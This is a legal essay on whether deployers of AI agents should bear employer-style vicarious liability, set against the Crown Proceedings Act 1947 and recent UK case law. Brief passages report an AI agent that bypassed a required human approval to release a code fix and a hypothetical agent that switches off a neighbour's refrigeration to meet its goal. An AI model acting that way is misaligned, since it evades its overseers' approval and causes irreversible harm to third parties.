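# Vicarious liability for AI agents and the comparison with the Crown Proceedings Act

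## Vicarious liability and the work AI agents do for deployers

Vicarious liability is a rule that makes one person, usually an employer, pay damages for a tort that someone else committed. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian at work, the pedestrian can claim from the delivery company, even if it chose the driver well, trained him properly and maintained the van. Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the Crown (the sovereign as the party sued over acts of government) has been liable for its servants' torts in the United Kingdom in much the same way as an employer. Businesses and public bodies now give AI agents some of the work that employees used to do. Lawyers disagree about whether these deployers should be liable for harm the agents cause, as an employer would be for harm caused by an employee.

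A claimant who relies on vicarious liability must show that someone committed a tort, that this person (the tortfeasor) stood in the right kind of relationship to the defendant, and that the tort was closely enough connected to that relationship. The leading modern account of the English law is the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). Lord Burrows, writing for a unanimous court, began by explaining that this liability is unusual because the law holds the defendant jointly responsible for the tortfeasor's breach of duty, even though the defendant has broken no duty of its own.

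This distinguishes vicarious liability from direct liability, where defendants pay for breaching their own duties, and from torts of strict liability, which make defendants personally liable without proof of fault. An employer can be liable without fault under either strict or vicarious liability, but vicarious liability derives from the employee's tort and cannot arise without one.

### The two-stage test

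For most of the twentieth century the English rule was fairly settled. An employer was liable for torts that employees committed in the course of their employment, but not for those of independent contractors. From 2001 the courts widened the rule, mainly to deal with claims about the sexual abuse of children and partly because working arrangements had changed. In *BXB* the UK Supreme Court drew the cases together into a two-stage test, and a claimant must satisfy both stages. The court restated the test in *X v Lord Advocate* (2025), where both sides accepted that it also applies in Scotland.

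Stage one concerns the relationship between the defendant and the tortfeasor, which must be employment or something "akin to employment". Usually there is an undisputed contract of employment. Where there is none, the court compares the arrangement with employment. It may consider whether the worker is paid in money or in kind, how integral the work is to the organisation, how much control the defendant has, who benefits from the work, how people gain and lose the role, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a heavy bag of rice on the claimant's back. The prison service was vicariously liable because the kitchen work was part of running the prison.

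Stage two concerns the link between the relationship and the tort. The wrongful conduct must be "so closely connected with acts that the tortfeasor was authorised to do" that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. It is not enough that the tort would not have happened without the job. In *Morrison* (2020), a supermarket's internal auditor, whose task was to pass payroll data to the external auditors, also put the data online. His job gave him the data, but the company was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a vendetta against it rather than doing its business.

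The claim in *BXB* failed at the second stage. An elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation had raped a member of the congregation at his home. The trial judge awarded her £62,000 against the organisation, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court accepted that an elder's unpaid role was akin to employment, but found that he was not doing any work as an elder at the time and that she had gone to speak to him as a close friend.

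A recent decision went the other way and shows how far the second stage can reach. In *The Estate of Claudia Edwards Bethel v Attorney General of The Bahamas* (2026), a senior immigration officer had taken a woman from a detention centre into his own custody and raped her. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held his employers vicariously liable because he committed the rapes while purporting to use his powers as an officer. The employers' counsel pointed out that handing her over to him had breached protocol. The judges replied that many employers have been held liable for conduct they had expressly forbidden, and agreed with the claimant's side that a different rule would encourage employers to write protocols simply to escape liability.

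The exclusion of independent contractors has survived these developments, and it can be harsh on claimants. In *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (2026), two door supervisors restrained a man outside a Wetherspoon pub so forcefully that they dislocated his hip. Their employer, a security company, went into liquidation and was then dissolved. A county court judge ordered the pub operator to pay £69,775.50, but the High Court reversed the order. The law firm CMS reports in *Vicarious liability and independent contractors* that the Court of Appeal unanimously sided with the pub operator. The security company was a true independent contractor, so the pub operator would be liable for its staff only if control and responsibility had in substance passed to the pub operator. The injured man was left with his judgment against the dissolved security company.

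### Why the employer pays

Judges and academics have long argued about what justifies vicarious liability. In the *Christian Brothers* case of 2012, Lord Phillips gave five reasons: the employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance; the employee was acting on the employer's behalf; the activity was probably part of the employer's business; the employer created the risk of the tort by giving the employee the work; and the employer had some control over the employee.

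Later judgments have not given the five factors equal weight. In *Cox*, Lord Reed gave little independent weight to the employer's means or to control. Control now means only that the employer can direct what the worker does, not how, though the Court of Appeal noted in *Burger* that he also said a complete lack of control would count against liability. The remaining argument, based on benefit, burden and risk, is that an organisation that profits from work done inside it, and creates a risk by assigning that work, should also bear the cost when the work goes wrong. The UK Supreme Court described this in *BXB* as apparently the core idea. It rejected the deep-pockets argument, saying that although the organisation clearly had more money than the elder, that was no reason to stretch the doctrine beyond its limits.

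The other familiar justification is deterrence, since an employer that has to pay for its employees' torts has a reason to hire, train and supervise them better. Lord Reed observed in *Armes* (2017) that the English cases had not relied on deterrence as part of the policy behind vicarious liability. It does figure in the debate about AI, however. The lawyers whom Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gathered for its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) listed it among the general aims of civil liability, alongside accountability and compensation, and treated the wish not to stifle innovation as a balancing factor.

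English judges decide vicarious liability claims by applying the two-stage test. They consider the underlying policy, that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its burdens, only as a final check in difficult cases. A claimant therefore cannot win just by showing that a company profits from an AI agent and has created a risk by using it. Those facts are a reason to extend the law, but the claimant still needs a rule that does so.

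### What "agent" means, and what AI agents do

The word "agent" is ambiguous here because it has an everyday sense, a legal sense and a technical sense. In everyday speech an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does, or something that produces an effect, as a cleaning agent does. In law an agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. A sales agent who signs a contract for a manufacturer can bind the manufacturer to it. Statutes sometimes define the word more broadly. The UK Supreme Court set out in *X v Lord Advocate* that "agent" in the 1947 Act includes an independent contractor whom the Crown employs.

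An AI agent is software, and calling it an "agent" does not determine its legal position. Engineers have no agreed definition, but IMDA says that AI agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, typically does the planning. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks and chooses among the tools its builders have connected to it, such as a web search, a database query or a command to another machine. If the first approach fails, it can try another. An AI agent can therefore carry out a task itself, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text for a human to act on. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the agent for its own purposes.

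Words like "choose" and "try" are natural in descriptions of what AI agents do, but they can mislead lawyers because choice and intention often decide cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used systems, also uses "pursue" and "choose", but notes that these words are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention or consciousness.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 individual actions that agents had taken through the company's public interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions, and a typical one was sending an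 email to a customer.

Humans were also involved in a smaller share of actions on harder work, 67% on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. These figures cover one company's customers, and Claude itself did the classifying. They date from late 2025 and early 2026, and use has grown quickly since. In a later study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

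AI agents have also begun to operate building equipment. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), Honeywell has introduced a system whose agents help operators understand the state of a building and can autonomously coordinate actions across its existing equipment. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) describes a rival product that carries out multi-step work in buildings under supervision. The cooling-system agent in ACHR News' *A New AI Tool for Cooling System Techs and Managers* only charts data, diagnoses faults and answers technicians' questions. These are trade-press accounts of new products, and they leave unclear how often such agents operate equipment unsupervised.

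Safeguards do not always work. A member of the IMDA group described an AI agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, before the change went live. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

### The cold store

In a hypothetical case, several food businesses rent space in a shared cold store, each with its own refrigeration unit. One of them, a frozen-food firm, runs the chillers for the whole building at night and gives the job to its night manager. One night the building nears the limit of its power supply. To reduce the load, the manager switches off a neighbour's unit without checking whether it is empty. By morning the neighbour has lost stock worth £100,000.

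The manager was negligent, because anyone in charge of a neighbour's refrigeration can foresee that food will spoil if it is switched off, and a reasonable person would have looked. He is an employee, which satisfies stage one. Running the chillers was his job and he did it badly, which satisfies stage two. The firm therefore owes the neighbour £100,000. The neighbour does not have to show any fault in how the firm hired, trained or supervised the manager. A staff handbook rule against switching off occupied units would not by itself protect the firm, as *Bethel* confirms. The neighbour could also sue the manager, though few night managers could pay £100,000.

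Now suppose the firm gives the same job to an AI agent. The firm connects it to the chiller controls and gives it the goal of keeping the food frozen and the load under the limit. The load rises, the agent switches off the neighbour's unit, and the same stock thaws and spoils, which an engineer can't undo by reversing the command.

The reasons for holding an employer liable seem to apply here as well, since the firm benefited from the work and created the risk by assigning it. But both stages of the two-stage test require a tortfeasor, and an AI agent cannot be one because it has no legal personality. The neighbour can still sue in negligence if a person was careless, perhaps someone at the firm who set the system up badly or someone at the developer, the company that built it. If everyone took reasonable care, that claim fails and the neighbour bears the £100,000 loss. Should the firm still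 have to pay, as it would have for its manager?

Lawyers and policymakers have three main answers. The first is to treat the deployer like an employer, so that it pays whenever its AI agent does something that would have been a tort if an employee had done it. The second is to hold the deployer only to its own duties, above all the duty to take reasonable care in choosing, setting up and supervising the system. This fits the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal body, that existing contract and tort principles will govern most AI harms, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *AI and liability* (2026). The third is to drop both the comparison with employees and the need to show carelessness, and either make the deployer strictly liable or let the injured person recover from the developer.

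## How the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown answer for its servants

Before the 1947 Act, nobody could sue the Crown in tort. A pedestrian knocked down by a Post Office van could sue only the driver, because the Post Office was then part of the Crown, whereas one hit by a grocer's van could sue the grocer. The rule went back to the thirteenth century, when English law settled that no one could sue the King in his own courts, and lawyers later supported it with the maxim that the King can do no wrong. Sir Thomas Barnes, then the government's chief litigation lawyer, pointed out in his article *The Crown Proceedings Act, 1947* that the immunity was not at first unique to the King, since petty lords did not have to answer in their own courts either.

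Contract claims were easier. A supplier whom the Crown had not paid could bring a "petition of right". This needed royal permission, but the Attorney General almost always recommended granting it. A petition of right could not be used to claim for a tort.

### Suing the servant instead

Crown servants never shared the Crown's immunity. The driver of the Post Office van was liable for his own carelessness like anyone else, and orders from a superior gave him no defence. The Crown normally ran the defence in his name and paid the costs and damages if he lost.

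Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, argued for the Bill in the House of Lords in March 1947. He accepted that the old practice did little harm where the injured person could identify the wrongdoer, but the Crown had no legal duty to pay. If it was unclear whether a driver had been on duty or on a joyride, a private employer could dispute the point in court. In a Crown case the court could not decide the matter because, as Jowitt explained in Hansard (1947), the Crown alone decided whether to pay on a servant's behalf. Officials had devised a scheme in which an arbitration settled whether the Crown ought in fairness to pay for the driver before the action against him went ahead.

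Jowitt was more troubled by accidents with no identifiable wrongdoer. An Army lorry might run someone down without the victim getting its number, when many Army lorries had been using the road and every driver was certain that it was not him. Or soldiers practising with flame-throwers might set fire to some hayricks, and nobody could tell which soldier, if any, was careless. The owner of the ricks could not sue the officer in charge either, because he was the soldiers' fellow servant of the Crown, not their employer. In such cases there was no identifiable servant whose liability the Crown could cover, and the most it could offer was a friendly arbitration.

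Accidents on government property raised a further difficulty. The occupier of premises is legally responsible for certain dangers on them, such as an unlit staircase or a hole in the floor, but if the Crown was the occupier, there might be no servant who had personally broken a duty. Government departments therefore supplied a "nominated defendant", an official whom the claimant could sue as if he were the occupier. The Attorney-General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, described the practice to MPs in the debate printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1947). The government did not dispute the assumption that the nominated person was responsible for the premises, although everyone involved knew that this was often untrue.

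In *Adams v Naylor* (1946), the House of Lords, sitting as the final court of appeal, disapproved of nominating a defendant to get round the Crown's immunity and refused to continue the practice. The case concerned children injured in a derelict minefield, and the nominated defendant was an army officer. Jowitt evidently had this accident in mind when he told peers about children who wandered into a minefield after shifting sand dunes had buried its fences and warning boards. No particular person had caused this. In October 1946 an MP said to Shawcross that in many cases departments could no longer put up "dummy defendants" and pay the damages awarded against them, and asked whether the government would now bring in a Bill (Hansard, 1946).

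The next case, *Royster v. Cavey* (1946), showed what the ruling meant for claimants. According to the summary in Lloyd's Law Reports, a worker at a Royal Ordnance Factory had fallen into an unlighted trench. The Treasury Solicitor nominated the factory's superintendent as defendant, and the worker sued him for negligence and breach of the Factories Act 1937. The county court found neither proved. On appeal, the evidence was that the superintendent did not occupy the factory and owed the worker no duty. The government was willing to be sued through its nominee, but Lord Justice Bucknill concluded, in a passage quoted in a digest of the case, that the court could not give judgment against a defendant who was in truth under no liability at all.

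Viscount Simon, a former Lord Chancellor, thought this so urgent that in February 1947 he introduced his own short Bill dealing only with occupiers. Jowitt replied that a complete Bill was nearly ready, based on the principle that "we should treat the Crown just as we do any ordinary employer" (Hansard, 1947). A government committee had begun work on the idea in 1921 and produced a draft Bill in 1927, which lay unused for twenty years, partly because the armed services had misgivings. The new Bill became law on 31 July 1947 and came into force on 1 January 1948, with its tort provisions backdated to 13 February 1947, the day the Bill was introduced.

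Shawcross told MPs that the government was taking the general law as it stood, with any imperfections it had, and putting the Crown as far as possible in the position of a private citizen or, more exactly, a company. The Act therefore gave injured people a new defendant for existing torts without creating new torts.

### Section 2, clause by clause

Section 2(1) of the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* makes the Crown subject to the liabilities in tort that it would have "if it were a private person of full age and capacity". It then lists three heads of liability:

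(a) torts that the Crown's servants or agents commit;

(b) breaches of the duties that an employer owes to its own servants or agents at common law (judge-made law, as opposed to statute);

(c) breaches of the common-law duties that go with owning, occupying, possessing or controlling property.

The opening words are a deeming clause, a provision that requires a court to treat something as true although it is not. Here the court must treat the Crown as an ordinary adult and ask whether that person would be liable. The Act needs no such fiction for the servant, a human being who could always be sued.

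Head (a) is the Crown's vicarious liability. Suppose a government food depot, rather than a private firm, had employed the night manager who switched off a neighbour's refrigeration in the cold store. Before the Act, the neighbour would have had to sue the manager and rely on the Crown to pay the £100,000. Since the Act, the neighbour can sue the Crown as of right. The Act should also help someone run down by a lorry in the convoy. If he can prove that one of the Army's drivers hit him carelessly, he has a claim against the Crown as their common employer and does not need to find out which driver it was.

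Heads (b) and (c) concern duties that the Crown itself owes as an employer or occupier, so a claimant can succeed under either without showing that any individual servant committed a tort. The worker in *Royster* and the children in *Adams* needed claims of this kind.

Parliament deliberately left gaps in the list. Barnes thought it would be attractive but impossible simply to enact that the Crown could be sued in tort, because governments do things that no private person does, such as keeping an army, and because statutes often fix a Crown servant's duties, whereas a private employer directs its own staff. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, in a 1948 book on the Act that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *X v Lord Advocate*, described the result as the old immunity with "very wide exceptions". The Crown has no general liability in tort, so a claimant has to bring the case within one of the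 exceptions, even if the same claim would succeed against a company.

Section 2(1) ends with the proviso, which limits head (a) alone. A claimant can sue the Crown under that head for a servant's or agent's act or omission only if, apart from the Act, the claimant could also have sued "that servant or agent or his estate" in tort. The reference to the estate covers servants or agents who have died. In an ordinary case the proviso changes nothing. The neighbour could have sued the careless night manager, so the neighbour can sue the Crown.

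Under section 2(2), the Crown is liable for breaking a statutory duty if the duty binds both the Crown and people other than the Crown and its officers. Shawcross mentioned the Factory Acts as an example. Barnes contrasted them with the Minister of Education's duty to promote the education of the people of England and Wales. No private person has such a duty, and Barnes thought that a minister who neglected it should answer to Parliament, not to a court.

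Section 2(3) removes a defence that employers had under the older law. An employer was not liable for how an officer carried out a duty imposed by the law itself rather than by the employer's instructions. Many Crown servants get their powers directly from statute, so this defence could have defeated many claims under head (a). The subsection therefore deems the officer's functions to come solely from lawful instructions given by the Crown. Under section 2(4), where a statute excludes or caps the liability of a department or officer, the Crown gets the same protection.

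Under section 2(5) the Crown is not liable for anything that a person does while discharging, or purporting to discharge, judicial responsibilities, or in connection with carrying out court orders. Barnes justified this on the ground that the Crown must not interfere with such work. He believed that vicarious liability rested on the employer's power to control and direct the servant, which was the orthodox view in 1948. Judges now give control much less weight, though it mattered a great deal in *X v Lord Advocate*.

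Section 2(6) limits the officers for whom the Crown is liable. The Crown must have appointed the officer, directly or indirectly, and the officer's whole salary must have come from central government funds at the time, so an officer paid partly by a local authority would not qualify. The Act also covers an officer who was not being paid this way at the time, if the Treasury certifies that a holder of that office normally would be. Lord Llewellin proposed this small extension during the committee stage, as reported in Hansard (1947).

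Section 38 defines "agent" to include independent contractors, but section 40(2)(d) provides that the Crown has no greater liability for them than a private person would have. Without that limit, the definition might suggest that the Crown is liable for every builder or security company it hires, which would go far beyond the liability of private businesses.

Parliament also exempted some activities from liability. The original section 9 protected the Post Office against claims for ordinary lost or late mail, and section 10 barred most claims for injuries that one member of the armed forces caused another on duty. Jowitt defended the military exemption by asking whether a trooper wounded in the Charge of the Light Brigade could have sued Lord Raglan for blundering. He admitted that the service departments had made him include it. Parliament repealed section 9 in 1969 and section 10 in 1987,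 though ministers can revive section 10.

### X v Lord Advocate

For a long time it was unclear how head (a) fitted with the common law, which had changed a good deal since 1947. The UK Supreme Court dealt with the question in December 2025, in a case about a sheriff (a judge in Scotland's local courts).

The claimant is a lawyer whose identity the court has protected. She alleges that in May 2018 the sheriff put his hand on her cheek in the reception area of the court. She says that in July he had her brought to his chambers, hugged her twice and patted her on the bottom as she left, all without her consent. Two weeks later he allegedly sat next to her on a train and put his hand on her inner thigh. She complained to the Judicial Office, and in August he made a video call to her phone, which she did not answer. She claims that the first three incidents were assaults and that all four together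 were harassment. The sheriff denies the allegations and no court has ruled on them. The judges assumed they were true only to decide whether the Crown could be vicariously liable. The First Minister removed him in 2024, after a tribunal had considered his fitness for office.

The Scottish courts disagreed about whether a sheriff's relationship with the Crown was akin to employment. Lord Clark, at first instance, thought it was, because the government had a part in appointing, paying and removing the sheriff. He would have let the claim proceed for the two incidents at the court, but not for those on the train and the phone, which he regarded as personal matters. He also ruled that the assault claims were out of time. The appeal judges held that the relationship was not akin to employment, so the claim against the Crown failed entirely. The claimant appealed to the Supreme Court.

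Her main argument was that section 2(1)(a) was self-contained. It makes the Crown liable for its "servants", she said, and a sheriff is a servant of the Crown. If so, the statute had already settled the first stage of the modern two-stage test, and she did not have to show that the sheriff was like an employee. The judges noticed that this was an odd position for a claimant, because it meant arguing that the modern widening of vicarious liability was irrelevant to the Crown.

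Lord Reed and Lord Burrows, with whom the other three judges agreed, rejected it. In their view, section 2(1)(a) brings in the whole of the common law of vicarious liability as it would apply to a private person, and does not treat the first stage as satisfied whenever the wrongdoer is a Crown servant. The subsection also brings in the law as it stands today. The Act mentions only servants and agents, but the Crown can now also be liable for people whose position is akin to employment, because courts have since extended private employers' liability that far. The judges supported this with the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts generally read its words in the light of later changes, including changes in technology and the law, unless the wording prevents it.

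The claimant then had to show that a sheriff's relationship with the Scottish Government was akin to employment. The judges held that it was not, for two linked reasons. The first was that the government does not control how sheriffs do their judicial work and "can tell a sheriff neither what to do nor how to do it". The judiciary decides where and when sheriffs sit and which cases they hear, and the First Minister can remove a sheriff only if a special tribunal recommends it. The second, more important reason was that judges must be independent of the government, which is often a party to the cases they hear. The government ultimately funds sheriffs' salaries, but this did not outweigh the other two points.

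Both sides accepted that the alleged conduct was not the discharge of a judicial responsibility, so the exclusion in section 2(5) did not apply. But the judges did not accept that an exclusion for judicial acts proves that the Crown would otherwise be liable for judges.

The judgment had a mixed reception on a mailing list for scholars of private law. Haim Abraham of University College London thought the judges had concentrated on control and the separation of powers without fully considering the other factors. He thought the source of a judge's powers, the means the state provides for using them and the risks they create could have supported the opposite conclusion. Allen (2025), in *X v Lord Advocate [2025] UKSC 44*, thought the judges had reached the right result without using the most useful concept. He argued that a judge holds an office, and that lawyers should treat office as a separate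 category with its own rules on who is liable, instead of asking whether it resembles a job.

Neyers (2025), a Canadian law professor writing in the same thread, was surprised that the judges had not discussed the old rule about officers who exercise an independent discretion given to them by law, and wondered whether a British statute had removed it. Section 2(3) appears to have done so, since Barnes explained that its purpose was to take that defence away from the Crown. The judges omitted this subsection when they quoted section 2. The subsection may not have helped the claimant much, because judicial independence is a broader principle than the rule it removed. Still, relying on the government's lack of control is a little awkward when courts must, under the Act, treat an officer's legal functions as if the Crown had ordered them.

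Robert Stevens (2025), an Oxford professor also in the thread, thought that head (c) ought to have provided a remedy. Two of the alleged assaults took place inside the court building. He argued that in 1947 an English occupier owed a non-delegable duty to anyone they invited in, meaning that the occupier remained responsible for seeing that care was taken, whoever did the work. The Crown would therefore have been liable as the occupier, with no need for vicarious liability. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 ended the special position of invited visitors, and Stevens assumed that the Scottish Act of 1960 had done the same.

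The "always speaking" reasoning drew the sharpest criticism. The barrister Matthew Hoyle (2025) saw no reason for judges to read a 1947 Act by the current law of vicarious liability. He gave the example of an imaginary 1947 statute making the Crown liable in "contract". Lawyers then understood that word to cover claims for the return of money paid by mistake, but they no longer do. On the Supreme Court's approach, the Crown would therefore have escaped a liability that Parliament had meant to impose. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against section 2(1)(a) than against his imaginary statute, because an instruction to treat the Crown like a private person most naturally refers to what a private person would owe when the claim arises.

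The ruling ties the Crown's vicarious liability to that of private employers. If judges held businesses vicariously liable for what their AI agents do, government departments would presumably become liable too, without a new Act, as long as the wording of section 2 allowed it. The proviso to that section is the most likely obstacle.

### Why Parliament added the proviso

Lord Reed and Lord Burrows treated the proviso as a minor point near the end of their analysis, in paragraph 55, and found its purpose "not immediately obvious". Vicarious liability already requires a tort by the servant, and someone who commits a tort can normally be sued for it, so it is hard to see what a separate requirement of a cause of action against the servant adds.

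In books published in 1948, R M Bell and Glanville Williams both suggested that the drafter included the proviso out of extra caution about "act of state", a defence that can protect those who carry out certain acts of government policy abroad. The proviso made clear that the Crown would benefit whenever its servant had that defence. On this explanation, the proviso was strictly unnecessary, because an act covered by the defence is not a tort.

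Williams also gave an example in which the proviso would make a difference. A man driving for the Crown carelessly injures his wife. At that time spouses could not sue each other in tort, so the wife had no claim against her husband, even though he might be said to have committed a tort. The proviso would therefore defeat her claim against the Crown. The judges noted that Parliament had since changed the law on spouses, and they could not think of a modern equivalent.

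Neyers found the proviso much less mysterious. He wrote that lawyers in 1947 had not settled whether vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for the servant's tort or only treats the servant's act as the employer's own, and that they may still not have. Under the second theory, the employer can be liable even if the servant is not. Parliament could not know which theory the courts would adopt, and the proviso protected the Crown under both.

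Stevens agreed, explaining that without the proviso a claimant could get round a servant's personal immunity by suing the Crown. His main example was judges, who cannot be sued for defamation over what they say in a judgment. That example is not very convincing, because section 2(5) already excludes Crown liability for judicial acts. The married couple are better evidence. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), the Court of Appeal held a private employer liable for an injury that a husband had caused his wife in the course of his work, although she could not have sued her husband. Whether an employer could be liable for a servant who was personally immune was therefore an open question when the Act was passed, and the courts decided it against employers a few years later.

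This explanation fits the wording better than simple caution does, and it bears out Hoyle's complaint. Under the law of its time, the proviso left the Crown better off than a private employer in this one respect. It seems pointless only under the modern law, which makes an employer liable only if the servant committed a tort. After *Broom v Morgan*, a woman whose husband ran her down in a grocer's van could recover from the grocer, but she would have got nothing from the Crown if he had been driving for the Post Office. Parliament dealt with the problem in 1962 by allowing husbands and wives to sue each other, and did not change the proviso.

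## The case for treating a deployer like an employer

In the 1950s, a wife injured by her husband's driving at work could claim from his employer if he drove for a grocer, but not if he drove for the Crown. Advocates of employer-type liability for AI agents object to a similar difference in the cold-store example, where the neighbour can recover its loss from the frozen-food firm if the night manager makes the mistake, but perhaps not if the AI agent does. They would make the firm pay in both cases, even if it had not been careless itself.

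### The parity argument

The simplest argument for treating a deployer like an employer is that a business should not be able to remove a victim's claim by replacing a clerk with software. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, makes this argument in a passage from his blog that appears in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*. A company is liable if its human writers produce inaccurate summaries, and he sees no reason to excuse it if an AI agent writes them. He thinks a different rule would be "a massive handout to companies" and a reason to get rid of human staff, since the software would be cheaper and free the employer from liability. Air Canada has tried to avoid liability this way, arguing unsuccessfully before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

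Suppose, for illustration, that the night manager would spoil a neighbour's stock twice a year and an AI agent would do so three times, at £100,000 a time. With the manager, the firm pays £200,000 a year in damages. With the agent, it pays nothing if it took reasonable care in choosing, setting up and supervising the system, and the neighbours bear the £300,000 loss. The firm therefore saves money by switching to the worse operator. After several such losses, however, it could hardly claim that it was taking reasonable care by continuing to use the agent, so the incentive is strongest where accidents are rare and unexpected.

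*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) bases the argument on fairness to victims. It was written by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that the European Commission set up to advise on liability law. The group objected that people harmed by new technology might get no compensation, or less than people harmed in an equivalent situation by a human using conventional tools. It proposed a "principle of functional equivalence", under which a business that would have been liable for a human helper should be liable to the same extent for the autonomous technology it uses instead.

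Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), quotes a weaker statement of parity from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who write that people should not get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This concerns how careful deployers must be, so a deployer could accept it and still refuse to pay for accidents that happened despite its care.

The parity argument also depends on comparing the AI agent with a clerk rather than a machine. If the frozen-food firm had fitted an automatic switch that cut the power to the neighbour's unit whenever the load rose too high, it would not have been vicariously liable for the switch. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, puts software in the same category, describing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways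 that nobody anticipated. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior accepts that this passage stands in the way of her proposal for employer-type liability. She argues that it describes programs as they were "at present", in 2006, and that the description no longer fits AI.

Pinchas Huberman, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021), uses an example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott to support the comparison with a clerk. A crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, which is straightforward negligence. On another site, the operator does everything correctly but the crane is defective and tips over, so the claim is about a faulty product. On a third site, a computer operates a sound crane with nobody at the controls and makes the same mistake as the first operator, with the same result. Abbott says existing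 law treats this as another faulty product, but he thinks it is much closer to the human operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and does it in essentially the same way.

The cold store example partly supports Abbott. If the firm had used a simple switch, somebody would have wired it to the neighbour's unit, and a court could ask whether that person should have foreseen the danger. But nobody decided that the AI agent should turn off that unit that night. The agent chose this from several ways of reducing the load, as the manager would have done. The more of the job a business leaves to software, the less likely a claimant is to find a human decision to criticise.

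### An agent without legal personality

Even if the comparison with a clerk is right, vicarious liability requires somebody to have committed a tort, and software cannot commit one. Huberman would deal with this by creating a new legal category for machines with a physical form, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, that adapt their behaviour as they learn. He would treat them as "pure legal agents", a term he takes from a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Their actions could make the deployer liable, but they would have no rights, duties or liabilities of their own. An AI agent that controls a building's chillers has no body of its own, but it can do similar physical damage.

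Agency law normally also requires the agent and the principal to agree to the relationship, and the agent owes the principal duties of loyalty. Huberman argues that the law needs these rules because human agents have interests of their own, which may conflict with the principal's. He thinks the rules would add nothing for a machine, which has no such interests and acts only for its deployer. Lior agrees, and suggests that the danger with AI is "excessive loyalty", meaning that a system may take extreme measures to complete its task. The cold store is a good example, since the agent sacrificed a neighbour's food to keep the load under the limit.

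Huberman also needs a way for courts to treat what a machine does as conduct. He borrows one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, which is much faster than reading its code. Dennett called this taking an "intentional stance". Similarly, Huberman wants judges to ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did, instead of searching its software for a defect. He acknowledges that this is a legal fiction. It would not commit the courts to any view about whether machines have beliefs or wishes.

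To explain why the deployer should pay for this conduct, Huberman considers a theory of the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib, who regards employer and employee as a single "composite" wrongdoer, so that the employee's act is the employer's own. Huberman finds this unconvincing for human employees, because the law sometimes lets an employer recover the damages from the careless employee, which would make no sense if the employer were the real wrongdoer. But he thinks the theory suits machines, which act only for their deployers and from which no deployer could recover damages anyway. On this view, the AI agent's act is the firm's act. English judges, however, hold the employer responsible for a tort that the employee committed, so to adopt this view they would have to change their theory of vicarious liability or wait for Parliament to do it.

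Lior reaches a similar result by a more practical route. She relies on *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the usual American name for an employer's vicarious liability. She compares an AI system, which never has any money, to a worker who is "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to be worth suing. One purpose of vicarious liability is to ensure that such a worker's victims still get paid. Lior also considers whether the law should treat AI systems like products, animals or "electronic persons" with some legal personality. She argues that under each of these comparisons, a human or company that controls the system still has to pay for the harm.

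She admits that her analogy is weak, saying there is "something inherently false" about calling AI systems servants. She uses it to argue for strict liability for whoever controls them, and acknowledges that some people would rather argue for that directly. They have a point, because if a business must pay whenever its AI system causes harm, the comparison with an employee does little except make the rule sound familiar. Huberman relies more heavily on the comparison. He would make deployers pay only for conduct that would be wrongful in a human, and regards making them pay for every harm as "foreign to tort law".

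### Who the deployer is

An employee usually has one obvious employer, whereas several businesses may have contributed to what an AI agent does. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem". One company may design the system, another may make it available and a third may use it. Huberman leaves open whether the manufacturer or the user should count as the deployer, and thinks policy should settle the question. Users set the tasks and benefit from the work, but manufacturers build in the behaviour that causes accidents.

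Lior would identify the responsible party in each case by asking who had most control over the system. She discusses a security robot that ran over a small child while patrolling a shopping centre. If the shopping centre owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it remotely, it would be liable as the principal. If the designer also knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, both would be liable, and the child could recover the full amount from either. This approach is flexible, but a business would struggle to know in advance whether it needed insurance.

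Control can also be a dangerous test for liability. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quotes an earlier writer's warning about applying ordinary agency law to AI. If principals are liable only for agents they control, users become less likely to pay as their systems become more independent, and a business could escape liability by failing to control its software.

This is less of a problem in English law, which has required only loose control since *Cox*. The frozen-food firm gave the AI agent its goal, connected it to the chillers and could withdraw it at any time, so the firm had much more control over the agent than the government has over a sheriff.

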